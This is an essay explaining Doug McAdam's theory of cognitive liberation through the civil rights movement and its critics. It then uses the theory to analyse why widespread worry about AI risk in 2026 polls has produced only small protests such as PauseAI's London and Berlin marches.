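# Cognitive liberation and public mobilization on AI risk

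## What did McAdam mean by cognitive liberation?

Cognitive liberation is the shift by which members of a group come to see their situation as unjust and as something they can change by acting together. The American sociologist Doug McAdam introduced the term in a 1982 book on the US civil rights movement, as part of a general account of how movements begin. The concept addresses why people put up with conditions they resent or fear for decades and then, occasionally, stop putting up with them. Public opinion on artificial intelligence raises a similar question, since many people say that AI worries them but few have protested about it. McAdam's idea is clearest in the case he built it on, the civil rights movement.

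That case is hard to explain if suffering by itself causes protest. In *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency, 1930-1970*, McAdam set out to explain why Black protest in the United States grew into a mass movement in the 1950s, when segregation, the loss of the vote and racial violence in the South were all more than half a century old. Some sociologists held that social strain builds up until people erupt, but McAdam replied that strain is far more widespread than protest. Others, the resource mobilization theorists, treated discontent as a constant and looked for changes in money, organization and outside support. In *Reading and Lecture notes for social movements classes*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver (2014) reports that McAdam tested both explanations and found that yearly measures of deprivation correlated only weakly with protest, and that outside money arrived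 after the protests had started. He also thought the resource mobilization theorists had overlooked changes in how people judge inequality, which may hold steady for generations while opinions about whether it is legitimate or permanent change a good deal.

### The political process model

McAdam's alternative was the political process model, in which a movement arises when three things are present. One is political opportunity, a change in the political environment that improves a group's chances of winning something by acting together. *Social Movements*, a 1988 survey of the field by McAdam, McCarthy and Zald, describes it as the "receptivity or vulnerability" of a political system to protest by a particular group. A war, an economic crisis, a large migration or a realignment among foreign powers can create such an opening, because each can change the conditions that let people in power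 safely ignore the group. The group also needs mobilizing structures, the organizations and informal networks that draw people into collective action, and without them it may miss the opening.

Even together, these two factors give a group only what McAdam in 1982 called a "structural potential" for action. He quoted the phrase again in *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement* (1999), his introduction to a new edition of the book. He wrote that "people and the subjective meanings they attach to their situations" stand between that potential and action. Cognitive liberation is his name for the change in those meanings.

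Cognitive liberation requires the members of a group to judge their situation unjust and to believe that they can change it by acting together. Sociologists call the second belief collective efficacy. People who see the injustice but lack this belief are likely to be fatalists, who think the outcome will be the same whatever they do. Those who believe they could change their situation but don't think it unjust see no reason to act. The beliefs must also be shared. One person who privately thinks that segregation is wrong and can be ended is not yet a case of cognitive liberation, if only because whether group action can work depends on how many others will join in.

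McAdam took his description of this shift from Piven and Cloward's *Poor People's Movements* (1977), a study of four twentieth-century American movements. The book describes three changes of mind that accompany the birth of a protest movement. First, the system, or the part of it that people meet in their own lives, loses legitimacy as people who used to accept their rulers' authority come to think the rulers and their arrangements wrong. Second, people who used to think those arrangements inevitable begin to assert rights, which imply demands. Third, people who had felt powerless start to think that they can do something to improve their position. The assertion of rights is the least obvious of these changes and arguably the pivotal one, because someone can think a sheriff or a landlord wicked for a lifetime without concluding that anybody owes them something different.

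### Blaming oneself and blaming the system

Piven and Cloward thought that people with a real grievance are slow to see it as an injustice because most societies teach them not to. Traditional societies present inequality as the will of God or the order of nature. In the United States, people credit wealth to hard work and talent, which implies that the poor deserve to be poor. Poor people who want to protest then have to overcome shame as well as fear.

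McAdam described the way out as system attribution, which means blaming a hardship on institutions or the people who run them rather than on oneself or fate. McAdam and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lee Ross's "fundamental attribution error", which they describe as the tendency to explain one's situation by personal causes when the causes lie in the circumstances. They expect isolated people to be especially prone to this error because they lack the information and perspective that others would give them. A tenant farmer who ends every year in debt to the landowner can put it down to bad luck or bad farming if he knows only his own accounts. If he compares notes at church with thirty other tenants, all of them in debt and some of them excellent farmers, he has a reason to look at how the landowner keeps the books.

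The evidence for this part of the argument is uneven. McAdam and colleagues call the link between isolation and self-blame an "educated supposition". They have firmer support for a related claim, since several surveys had found that people with more social ties feel more able to affect things. They also argue that existing groups help people mobilize in two ways that have little to do with belief. Such groups already have leaders and ways of passing on messages, so members can act soon after they come to see their situation differently. Members also have friendships and respect within the group that they do not want to lose. The four students who started the 1960 sit-ins in Greensboro, North Carolina, came to the idea in late-night talks in their dormitory rooms. A Dutch study that McAdam and colleagues cite shows that many people who agree with a protest's aims do not take part. The researchers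 interviewed 114 people before and after a large peace demonstration. Nearly three quarters did not reject its aims and might have been recruited, but only 4 percent of the 114 went.

The behavior of the authorities also matters to cognitive liberation. Ordinary people recognize a political opportunity through specific events, such as a president condemning something that earlier presidents passed over, or a court ruling for the side that had always lost. When officials who have ignored or punished a group for decades begin to treat it a little differently, the change is evidence that they can be influenced, and that evidence may matter more than the practical effect of what they did. This connects the political and psychological halves of McAdam's model, because a shift in power changes how officials act, which changes what people think they could win.

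### The civil rights case

The federal government withdrew its troops from the South in the 1870s and left race relations to the region's white elite. Southern states then took away the Black vote. Louisiana had 130,344 registered Black voters in 1896, about 5,000 after its constitution was revised in 1898, and 1,772 at the low point in 1916, according to figures Oliver takes from McAdam's book. Only about a tenth of Black Americans lived outside the South in 1900, so losing the vote there meant losing it nationally. Most Black southerners worked in cotton, where debt tied them to the land and the threat of lynching discouraged complaint. In 1921 President Warren Harding spoke of "fundamental, eternal, and inescapable differences" between the races. McAdam describes the outlook of Black Americans in these decades as fatalistic, and the educator Booker T. Washington said that he had never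 seen Black people "so discouraged and bitter". For half a century, people who thought that protest would achieve nothing were judging their prospects fairly accurately, so cognitive liberation in McAdam's sense is more than correcting a mistaken belief.

Then the cotton economy failed. The First World War cut off European immigration, and northern industry began to recruit Black workers from the South. Some 500,000 moved north in the 1910s, up from 200,000 in the decade before. Falling prices, the boll weevil (an insect pest) and later machinery reduced the need for labor on plantations, and after 1920 planters stopped trying to prevent Black workers from leaving. The number of Black farm operators dropped from 915,000 in 1920 to 267,000 in 1959. The system of control had existed largely to hold cheap labor in place, so it lost much of its purpose.

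The migrants could vote in the North. Between 1910 and 1960, the Black population of the United States rose by 92 percent, while the number of Black voters in presidential elections rose by 800 percent. Eighty-seven percent of the migrants settled in seven large industrial states that were crucial in presidential elections. According to McAdam, the Republican Thomas Dewey would have won the presidency in both 1944 and 1948 if the two parties' shares of the Black vote had been reversed.

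Other families left the land for southern cities, where Black organizations grew stronger. Rural Black churches were typically small and poor, with ministers who held several jobs. Urban congregations had more members, more money and better-educated ministers, and segregated city neighborhoods gave people some independence and physical safety. Black colleges grew quickly after 1940, as did the southern chapters of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organization that had been winning lawsuits against segregation one at a time. Lynchings fell between 1930 and 1955, which McAdam and colleagues attribute partly to southern fears that the federal government would now step in.

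Federal officials did begin to act, though reluctantly. Up to 1930 the Supreme Court had decided 43 percent of its race cases in favor of Black litigants; from 1931 to 1955 the figure was 91 percent. In 1941 the threat of a Black march on Washington led President Franklin Roosevelt to order an end to discrimination in employment and create a commission to pursue that goal. His successor, Harry Truman, appointed a national committee on civil rights in 1946 and ordered the desegregation of the armed forces in 1948. McAdam later gave much of the credit for Truman's boldness to the Cold War. McAdam notes that Truman risked more at home than Roosevelt had, because southern Democrats were threatening to leave the party, as they did in 1948. But American diplomats were pleading for reform because the Soviet Union was using American racism in its propaganda. In December 1952 the Justice Department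 made the same argument to the Supreme Court in a brief for the school segregation case that became *Brown v. Board of Education*.

McAdam also had several kinds of evidence that beliefs changed, according to Oliver. In 1934 the writer W. E. B. Du Bois noted that Roosevelt had called lynching murder, which everyone knew but presidents did not normally admit. "These things give us hope," he wrote. The singer Paul Robeson felt in 1939 that "change was in the air". In a 1947 survey, 75 percent of Black respondents thought that a son would have better chances in life than they had had, against 62 percent of white respondents. NAACP membership rose after favorable court decisions, and another study found that donations to Black organizations did too. By 1963, at the movement's height, 51 percent of Black respondents to a poll were willing to march and 47 percent to go to jail.

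Du Bois's remark fits the idea of a signal very well because the act was so small. Roosevelt never backed a law against lynching. McAdam describes him as silent on race throughout his presidency, which is too strong given the remark and the 1941 order. The other evidence is more indirect. Du Bois and Robeson were famous men, not a representative sample. The 1947 question was about a son's career, which a parent could expect to improve without thinking that protest would end segregation. The 1963 poll was taken eight years into the movement, so it cannot show what people believed before it started. The membership and donation figures are probably the best of this evidence, since people would join the NAACP or give money after a court victory if it had persuaded them that collective effort works. Even so, the figures show a response only among people prepared to join or give, and the movement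 that followed drew in many who had done neither.

Mass protest began in Montgomery, Alabama, in December 1955, when Black residents boycotted the city's buses after police arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her seat. Churches, colleges and NAACP chapters, which had grown since 1930, started half of all movement events between 1955 and 1960, and another 24 percent followed directly from events they had started. Leaders were often freer to protest because of their jobs, and 30 of 35 NAACP leaders had occupations that did not depend on white employers or customers. McAdam also used the concept to help explain the movement's decline, since people can lose the belief that they can change things. In the later 1960s Black Americans' sense of political efficacy fell, fewer expected white attitudes to improve, and slightly fewer were willing to take part in protest of any kind.

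### What McAdam changed

By the late 1990s the three-part model had become standard among scholars of social movements, but McAdam was unhappy with how they used it. He thought they wrote as if a favorable political shift "virtually compels mobilization" and left out interpretation. Some of his critics had said the whole approach had the same structural bias, and he largely agreed. In his revision he tried to put interpretation back at the center, and he changed the original idea in several places.

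McAdam now treated threat as a trigger in its own right. The sociologist Charles Tilly had given threat and opportunity equal weight in 1978, but later writers had neglected threat. McAdam thought this was a mistake above all for democracies, where people expect the state to respond to them and face few formal barriers to organizing, so a danger to their interests can mobilize them as readily as a new chance of gain. Like an opportunity, a threat has to be interpreted, and it prompts action only if enough people come to see it as a threat. Officials and opponents are interpreting events too. In McAdam's retelling, the State Department's alarm about Soviet propaganda and southern segregationists' alarm about the federal government were both part of how the civil rights conflict began. He therefore moved its start back to 1948 at the latest and treated Montgomery as the point when people outside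 established politics joined in.

The revision also brings in emotion, which the word "cognitive" had somewhat obscured. McAdam pairs one belief with anger at the injustice and the other with hope that people can put it right together. He considered a movement "highly unlikely" unless people held both beliefs and felt strongly enough to act on them. In a note to the same essay, however, he quotes a chapter he was writing with the sociologist Ron Aminzade, in which they argue that emotion can move people to act with "seemingly no hope" of success. The two claims are compatible if the first is about how movements arise and the second is about why particular individuals join, which is roughly how the chapter divides them. But this leaves open how much hope a group facing a threat needs.

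McAdam made a larger correction about the churches. He now argued that saying the movement arose in Black churches leaves out how hard it was to win those churches over. Before the 1950s, observers commonly described them as conservative and more interested in heaven than in politics, and in Mississippi many local ministers were still an obstacle to organizers well into the 1960s. Early leaders had to persuade congregations that protest was part of being a member. After that, recruitment became much easier. Economists and political scientists had long worried about the free-rider problem, in which a rational person stays home and lets others win benefits that everyone will enjoy. But in a congregation that has taken up the cause, members who stay home lose the good opinion of the people closest to them, so taking part becomes the easier choice.

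Finally, the revision separates cognitive liberation from framing, which means presenting an issue so that it suggests who is to blame, what should be done and why one should act. By 1999 McAdam distinguished the two by timing and purpose. Framing is mostly the deliberate work of activists who already see themselves as engaged in a struggle and want to win over recruits, journalists or politicians. Some people must first come to see a struggle in what they had taken to be just the way things are, and that earlier change is less planned and much less certain. The two are easy to confuse because a good frame aims at much the same beliefs. In 1988 McAdam and colleagues had listed cognitive liberation among several names for the change of consciousness behind collective action, and had treated research on framing as a refinement of the same idea. Gamson (1992), in *Talking Politics*, writes that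 the frames movements use must convey that "we" can do something, not merely that something can be done. He adds that they also need a "they", since without human opponents the target remains an abstraction like hunger or war.

McAdam thought the emergence of a movement could be predicted only in general terms. An astute observer in 1950 could have foreseen that the fight over race would spread beyond the politicians and lawyers already involved, he thought, but nobody could have predicted that this would happen in Montgomery in December 1955. He also thought that favorable conditions never guarantee a movement. In his view, hardly anyone usually protests even when a threat or opportunity is plainly present.

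## Must people believe in change before they act?

McAdam claimed that a movement needs people who believe their situation is unjust and that they can change it together. He also claimed that they must come to believe this before the movement starts. Both claims are hard to test, because the most obvious evidence that people believed in change is that they protested. A historian who infers the beliefs from the protest cannot use them to explain it, and will find cognitive liberation in every movement and in no quiet population, whatever people thought at the time.

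To avoid circular reasoning, a researcher would have to ask people what they believe before it is clear whether a movement will form. The researcher would also have to ask the same questions in places where no movement forms, since beliefs that are just as common there can't explain why one formed elsewhere. The questions would have to specify the goal, because someone may expect a march to embarrass the mayor without expecting it to end segregation.

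McAdam's evidence on civil rights falls well short of this, if only because he studied a single movement that grew large. He later criticized his whole field, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, for "selection on the dependent variable", which means studying only cases where the outcome occurred. Scholars who pick famous movements will usually find some threat or opportunity that came before them, but they will miss the places where similar threats and opportunities arose and no movement followed.

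An experiment that Gamson, Fireman and Rytina published in 1982 comes closer to an independent test. They paid volunteers to join 33 discussion groups on "community standards", supposedly to help settle a dispute between an oil company and a gas station owner it wanted to remove. The man running each session increasingly pressed them to make videotaped statements for the company, and by the end it was plain that the research was a front. Slightly fewer than half of the groups resisted, though all faced the same unfair treatment. As McAdam reads the results, a shared sense of injustice was essential to resistance but not sufficient, because people also needed to feel that they were a "we", and these participants were strangers. A great advantage of the design is that the researchers could watch people talk before they rebelled or gave in. But defying a stranger in a meeting room demands far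 less of people than joining a movement.

Circularity was also one of the charges that the sociologists Goodwin and Jasper (1999) made against political process theory in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*. They pointed out that a social movement is, by definition, people with grievances and common purposes who act together, so saying that movements require shared grievances and purposes only repeats the definition.

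Goodwin and Jasper also complained that process theorists treat culture and emotion as if they were structures. The phrase "cognitive liberation" suggests a radical change in how people see the world, but in 1982 McAdam described people picking up "cognitive cues" that the political system was becoming vulnerable. To Goodwin and Jasper, this looked like a fairly instrumental judgment about whether the state would repress dissent. They objected in the same way when McAdam treated Martin Luther King's Christian themes as an effective frame. King was a Baptist minister with a doctorate in theology, and he may have used those themes because he thought they were true.

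McAdam accepted much of this criticism in his 1999 revision, but he still described the start of a movement as a general sequence of steps, while his critics wanted to stop looking for one. They also cited his concession that the gay rights movement took off after the 1969 Stonewall riot, just as Richard Nixon's election had made national politics less favorable to it. If so, a movement's hopes need not come from an improvement in its political position.

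### Acting without hope

The Warsaw Ghetto uprising of 1943 is probably the hardest case for McAdam's theory. Jewish fighters fought German forces who had already deported most of the ghetto's inhabitants to their deaths. They had no political opening and did not expect to live. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, many ghetto fighters knew they could not save even the Jews who remained, and fought for Jewish honor and revenge. In *Opportunity, honor, and action in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of 1943*, the sociologist Einwohner (2003) used the case to argue that collective action does not always require opportunity.

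Einwohner later compared Warsaw with the ghettos of Vilna and Łódź, drawing on about 120 video testimonies by survivors. Ozacky Stern's (2024) review of the resulting book, *Hope and Honor*, describes how differently people in the three ghettos judged what awaited them. In Warsaw they decided to resist after concluding that the Germans meant to kill them all, a loss of hope that made fighting possible. In Vilna most people opposed an armed uprising because they hoped to survive by working and obeying, as the head of the ghetto's Jewish council kept telling them they would. Members of the Vilna underground eventually left to join partisans in the nearby forests. Łódź was cut off from its surroundings and had no armed resistance, and much of the defiance there was aimed at the ghetto's own Jewish leader.

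The ghetto fighters' case seems to refute McAdam's claim as a universal law. People who are certain to lose everything may act together without expecting to improve their group's situation. The fighters did believe they could change how they would die, which mattered enormously to them. But if any purpose counts as change, nobody ever acts without believing in change, and the claim becomes circular again. The claim may still hold where people have something left to protect and can stay home without being killed, which covers nearly all protest in democracies. The case also doesn't count against the need for a belief in injustice. The fighters were a small part of the ghetto, and most were young people without families to care for.

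The Iranian revolution poses a different difficulty. Mass protests and strikes brought down the shah's monarchy in early 1979, although the CIA had predicted a hundred days earlier that it would remain stable. The sociologist Charles Kurzman argued in 1996 that the opportunity Iranians perceived did not match the actual strength of the state. The shah could still use force, but people saw the opposition growing and took that as their opportunity. In a summary of his later book, Kurzman notes that even many of the revolutionaries were pessimistic about ousting the shah.

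Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, argues that participants in a revolution act largely on their best guesses about what others will do, and that these guesses can change too fast for participants or observers to predict. The guesses can also be self-fulfilling. If enough people expect the streets to be full tomorrow, they go out and fill them, and a government that was secure last week may no longer be secure.

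Iran therefore supports McAdam on the importance of interpretation, but it counts against the chain in which power shifts, officials behave differently and people draw hope from that behavior. It also weakens the claim about timing. If people decide that a protest can work on the morning they hear their neighbors are going, belief comes before action by only an hour or two, and a survey taken the previous year would have missed it. McAdam seems to accept this, citing Kurzman's work on Iran for the possibility that people occasionally see a new threat or opportunity when their circumstances have not changed.

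### What surveys and experiments have found

Psychologists have measured these beliefs directly, usually with questionnaires. The first large synthesis, *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008), combined results from 182 independent samples. It examined how closely collective action correlated with a sense of injustice, with group efficacy (much the same as collective efficacy) and with identity, meaning how strongly people identified with their group or with a movement. Collective action included support for protest and willingness to join one, as well as actual participation. The table gives average correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

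| Belief or attachment | All studies | Intention to act | Behavior | Incidental disadvantage | Structural disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | .35 | .36 | .21 | .41 | .28 |
| Efficacy | .34 | .36 | .25 | .39 | .25 |
| Identity | .38 | .37 | .30 | .40 | .39 |

Psychologists call correlations of this size medium. A correlation of .34 means that differences in efficacy account for about 12 percent of the variation in collective action. For behavior, the correlation is .25, or about 6 percent of the variation. It is easier to explain why people say they would protest than why they actually do, though intentions have some predictive value. In one study of Dutch farmers, willingness to demonstrate predicted who took part two years later.

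The last two columns matter more for McAdam because he developed his idea to explain cases of structural disadvantage. A structural disadvantage, such as racial inequality, is built into the society, while an incidental one, such as a rise in tuition fees, comes from a particular event or decision. Injustice and efficacy were weaker predictors where the disadvantage was structural, though the gap for efficacy became statistically uncertain once van Zomeren and colleagues allowed for differences in research method. Identity was an equally strong predictor for both. The team also found a correlation of .49 for measures of angry or resentful feelings about injustice, against .34 for cooler judgments that something was unfair, which supports the complaint that process theorists had neglected emotion.

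None of these averages shows by itself that belief came first. Some of the "behavior" was protest that people reported having already done, so the action came before the researchers measured the belief. To test causation, van Zomeren and colleagues separated the studies that had either manipulated the belief in an experiment or measured it before the action. The average for efficacy was .36 both in those studies and in the rest, and the two averages for injustice were also similar. They took this as strong support for the idea that the beliefs lead to action. It is good evidence that they can, but it doesn't rule out that action affects belief just as strongly.

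*Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage* (Agostini and van Zomeren, 2021) is a much larger synthesis, covering 403 samples and 123,707 people. It confirmed the earlier pattern and added moral conviction as a fourth motive. All four motives also applied to members of advantaged groups acting in solidarity with others. Efficacy again correlated more strongly with intentions and similar measures (.40) than with behavior (.24). Causal evidence was still scarce, as only 7 of 216 results on efficacy and 9 of 259 on injustice came from designs that allowed a causal conclusion.

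Even good causal evidence of this kind would not show that both beliefs are necessary. A correlation shows that people with more of a belief tend to act more, but many people could still act with very little of it. The model that best fitted the 2008 data added the separate contributions of injustice and efficacy. McAdam's claim is closer to a multiplicative model, in which people who lack either belief do not act at all. Testing it would require counting the people who protest even though they think protest is useless.

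Research on climate activism distinguishes the belief that a problem can be solved from the belief that activism will help solve it. Researchers surveyed 2,164 American adults about global warming in October and November 2008, and an analysis appeared in 2014. About 17 percent had contacted an official, attended a rally or meeting, or supported an organization working on the issue in the previous year. Among the 1,706 who thought that warming was happening, beliefs about the problem, together with education, explained 21 percent of the variation in activism. Perceived danger had a standardized weight of .29 in that model, compared with .08 for the belief that humans could reduce warming.

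The full model explained 52 percent of the variation in activism. Among other things, it added whether people thought that contacting officials, going to rallies and supporting organizations would have any effect, how active they already were in politics, and how much they talked to others about the issue. The increase is large, but it partly reflects overlap between these factors and activism itself, because someone who attends political meetings and lobbies friends about the climate is already close to being a climate activist. The activism scale also combined past actions with intentions for the coming year, and everyone answered only once. The survey therefore can't show that belief came first, though it suggests that thinking a problem solvable does little by itself to make people act.

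### Convinced people who stay home

McAdam himself produced some of the best evidence that belief is not enough. In a 1986 study, he used applications to Freedom Summer, the 1964 project that brought mostly white northern students to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach, to compare accepted applicants who went with those who withdrew. The applications were completed before the summer, so the comparison didn't depend on people's memories or on how the summer had changed them. Both groups strongly supported the cause, but those who went belonged to more organizations, had already done more civil rights work and had stronger ties to other volunteers.

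Belief still mattered, since people would not have applied to spend a dangerous summer in Mississippi without a good deal of it. But conviction can't explain who goes when everyone is convinced. An organizer with a long list of sympathizers may therefore gain more from introducing them to each other than from persuading them further. It also matters who their friends are. In later work that Goodwin and Jasper quote, McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen warned that social ties can hold people back from activism as well as draw them in.

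In a later study, McAdam and fellow sociologist Hilary Boudet chose communities for the danger they faced, not for whether they had protested. Between 2006 and 2011 they studied 20 American communities where companies had proposed large energy projects that the federal government said carried significant environmental risks. By the usual theories, these were good places to find a movement. Only one community produced one, and it was short-lived and tame. McAdam reports 28 protests in all, 24 of them in that community, with no arrests, injuries or property damage. In almost a third of the communities, people came to see the project as a good thing because it would bring jobs.

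This is the comparison with quiet places that the civil rights study lacked, and it is evidence against the idea that danger produces protest by itself. The communities that welcomed their projects fit McAdam's view that a threat leads people to act only if they see it as one. For the others, we cannot tell from protest counts alone whether few people worried, or whether many worried but thought opposition was pointless or had nobody to organize it. McAdam's theory predicts quiet in each case, but for different reasons.

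### Beliefs that come from taking part

Taking part may also create some of the beliefs that are supposed to lead to it. *Communities Change When Individuals Change* (Rao, 2021) draws on interviews with 21 activists and organizers in Chicago. Some said that movement work had politicized a part of their identity that had meant little to them before. One woman connected her Jewish identity with social justice only after she went to work for an organization. Rao uses the term "virtuous cycle," from the psychologists John Drury and Stephen Reicher, to describe how action can strengthen people's sense of power and identity, which then encourages more action. However, all 21 were active at the time, so the interviews probably missed people whom activism had left feeling powerless.

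Other people do start with a conviction. In a study of the early anti-abortion movement in California, which Goodwin and Jasper cite, the sociologist Kristin Luker found that two thirds of the activists interviewed had come across information that distressed them and then looked for a group that shared their values. But their distress doesn't show whether they expected to win, and belief in success is the conviction that seems most likely to grow out of action.

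The Montgomery bus boycott shows how people can act before they believe in larger change. Its organizers called it for a single day, with the backing of the city's leading Black ministers, and an estimated 90 to 95 percent of Black riders stayed off the buses. McAdam describes the elation that followed and suggests that if only half had stayed off, people would have felt deflated and the movement might have ended there. He thinks most would-be movements die quickly without an early success. Some people had to believe that a one-day boycott was worth trying, but that is a far more modest belief than that segregation would fall. Many others may have learned what they could do together only when they saw the buses go by nearly empty.

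## Why has worry about AI led to so little protest?

Most Americans are concerned about AI and think it is developing too fast, but only about 300 people joined what its organizers called the largest AI protest ever. McAdam's theory suggests several possible reasons. Worried people may not think anyone is wronging them, or they may think they can't do anything about it. They may also believe both that they are being wronged and that they can change this, as he considered necessary, but have nobody to protest with. Polls measure worry well but are rather poor at measuring these two beliefs.

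### Worry and turnout

In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that in a September poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came two days after that poll ended. It followed public warnings about rogue AI agents and included a question on human survival. Quinnipiac had also used the title in March, for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table also draws on Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The AI Policy Institute recruited volunteers from online panels, so its results are a less reliable guide to the whole population.

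| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | Sept. 24–28 | 2,140 US adults | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released Sept. 30 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released Sept. 30 | US adults | What US AI companies should do (four options) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
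| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 US adults | Has government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11 | 1,007 likely US voters | Safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 19–23 | 1,397 US adults | "How concerned are you about AI?" | 38% very concerned, 42% somewhat |

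Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute survey, a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's lost to safety standards but beat having no regulation by 63 percent to 17. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Many of the protests, however, call for a pause, meaning a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems, usually under a binding international agreement. Someone whose first choice is safety testing might well sign a petition for a pause, but is less likely to spend a day protesting for one.

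On February 28, 2026, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026), a campaign group that helped organize the march. The group's British branch puts the number at around 300 in its review, *One year of PauseAI UK*. The marchers may not all have come because of existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Another organizer, Pull the Plug, campaigns against harms AI is already causing. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk while other speakers raised different complaints, according to Transformer's account of the march, *Scream if you want to move slower!* Worry in Britain has since grown, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

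PauseAI held a rally in Berlin in mid-September, just after the heads of large AI companies warned publicly about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. It was one of the first such rallies in Germany, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026), an article on why so few people who worry about AI protest. A second rally, at the Brandenburg Gate on November 1, drew about 90 people by the organizers' count in PauseAI Deutschland's *PauseAI fordert am Brandenburger Tor ein internationales KI-Abkommen* (2026).

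Berliners do turn out for other causes. At least 18,000 people demonstrated there on September 12 for climate protection, social justice, anti-racism and democracy, according to ntv's *Mindestens 18.000 Menschen demonstrieren für Zusammenhalt* (2026). Nearly 100 organizations had called that march, so it drew roughly 180 people per organization. A few of these organizations were surely big and many tiny, but the average still suggests that PauseAI's turnout of 90 was not unusual for a small group protesting alone.

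A shortage of people who think AI risk is both unjust and changeable is unlikely to fully explain turnout this low. If 1 percent of London's about nine million residents thought so, that would be 90,000 people, or 300 times the turnout in February. Sympathizers usually stay home, but 4 percent of those interviewed in the Dutch peace study went. Unless almost nobody in London holds this view of AI risk, many people who hold it did not march.

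### A wrong or an accident?

A person can hold both of McAdam's beliefs, either one, or neither, which gives four possible attitudes to AI risk. McAdam developed his theory for other cases, so the table below extends it. The statements in the table are illustrations, not survey answers.

| | People can change it by acting together | People cannot change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Unjust** | "They are gambling with our lives, and together we can make governments stop them." | "They have no right to do this, but nobody is going to stop them." |
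| **Not unjust** | "It would be a terrible accident, and enough public pressure could prevent it." | "Technology moves on, and if it kills us, that's bad luck." |

Cognitive liberation requires the combination in the top left cell. A person with any of the four attitudes could be badly frightened, so a poll that measures only worry can't show which attitude someone holds.

Extinction caused by AI is easy to see as an accident, because nobody at an AI company is trying to kill everyone. Segregation harmed one group for the benefit of another, whereas extinction would kill everyone, including the engineers. Extinction also hasn't happened, so someone worried about it can only point to a forecast, while a Black resident of Montgomery in 1955 could describe what a bus driver had said to her that morning.

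But exposing people to danger can wrong them before anyone is hurt. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has still wronged the pedestrians he passed, because he knew the danger and they had not agreed to it. Campaigners can make a similar case about AI. The companies building the most capable systems are few and well known. Their leaders did not ask the rest of the world for permission, and they know about the danger, since some of them are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

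Each AI company can say that it would gladly stop if its competitors did, and that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. People who accept this may blame "the race", which is about as abstract an opponent as Gamson's hunger or war. Public warnings from company heads are good evidence that the companies know the danger, but they can also make the companies harder to blame, because a firm that asks the government to regulate it looks less like a villain. The public's consent is also hard to rule out, because elected governments have allowed the development and about half of Americans use the products to look things up.

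Pollsters have come close to asking about injustice but have not asked about it directly. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 45 percent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29 percent did not have much, but people can distrust these leaders without feeling wronged by them. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. That question comes closer because it asks people to judge the companies' conduct. However, some may have thought going ahead was unwise rather than unjust, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

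People may also find it easier to see a wrong when a human means to do harm. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Transformer cites research by Social Change Lab that found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. But the obvious culprit in both cases is a criminal or an army, while a campaign for a pause needs people to blame AI developers.

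### Who could stop it?

As with global warming, believing that AI development can be stopped is different from believing that "people like me" can help stop it. The second belief requires the first, but someone can hold the first without the second. They may think that the United States and China could halt AI development by treaty next month, yet see no way to make either government more likely to try.

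Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) bears on the first belief. The polling firm surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the results. Seventy-five percent expected companies to develop "expert-level" AI, which would do a wide range of skilled work on its own, and 15 percent thought something would prevent it. For "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed the best people at almost every mental task, the figures were 67 and 23 percent. The 23 percent includes both people who expected the government to prevent it and people who expected the technology to fall short, so only some of them were hopeful about politics.

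People can expect something without thinking it unstoppable. A Montgomery resident in 1954 could have expected the buses to still be segregated the next year and also thought a boycott might work. The survey was also done before the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed what people expect.

Bryson Gillette quizzed respondents on what AI can already do. Among those who scored highest, 79 percent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 77 percent expected such AI to arrive anyway. Among those who scored lowest, the figures were 48 and 54 percent. Educating people about AI might therefore make them both more alarmed and more fatalistic. These figures compare different people, so they don't show that learning about AI changes anyone's mind, but they give little support to the hope that information alone will produce a movement.

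There is hardly any evidence on the second belief. In two survey waves in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about regulation, data centers, job loss and AI's likely effects in 13 areas, but not whether respondents thought they could influence any of it. The nearest figures are about politicians. According to Labow, 39 percent of Americans trust neither party to handle AI well, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 percent disapprove of President Donald Trump's handling of it. Such low trust could lead people to give up or to protest. The lack of evidence on the second belief is a serious gap because, in the 2008 climate survey, the belief that humans could reduce warming predicted little activism by itself.

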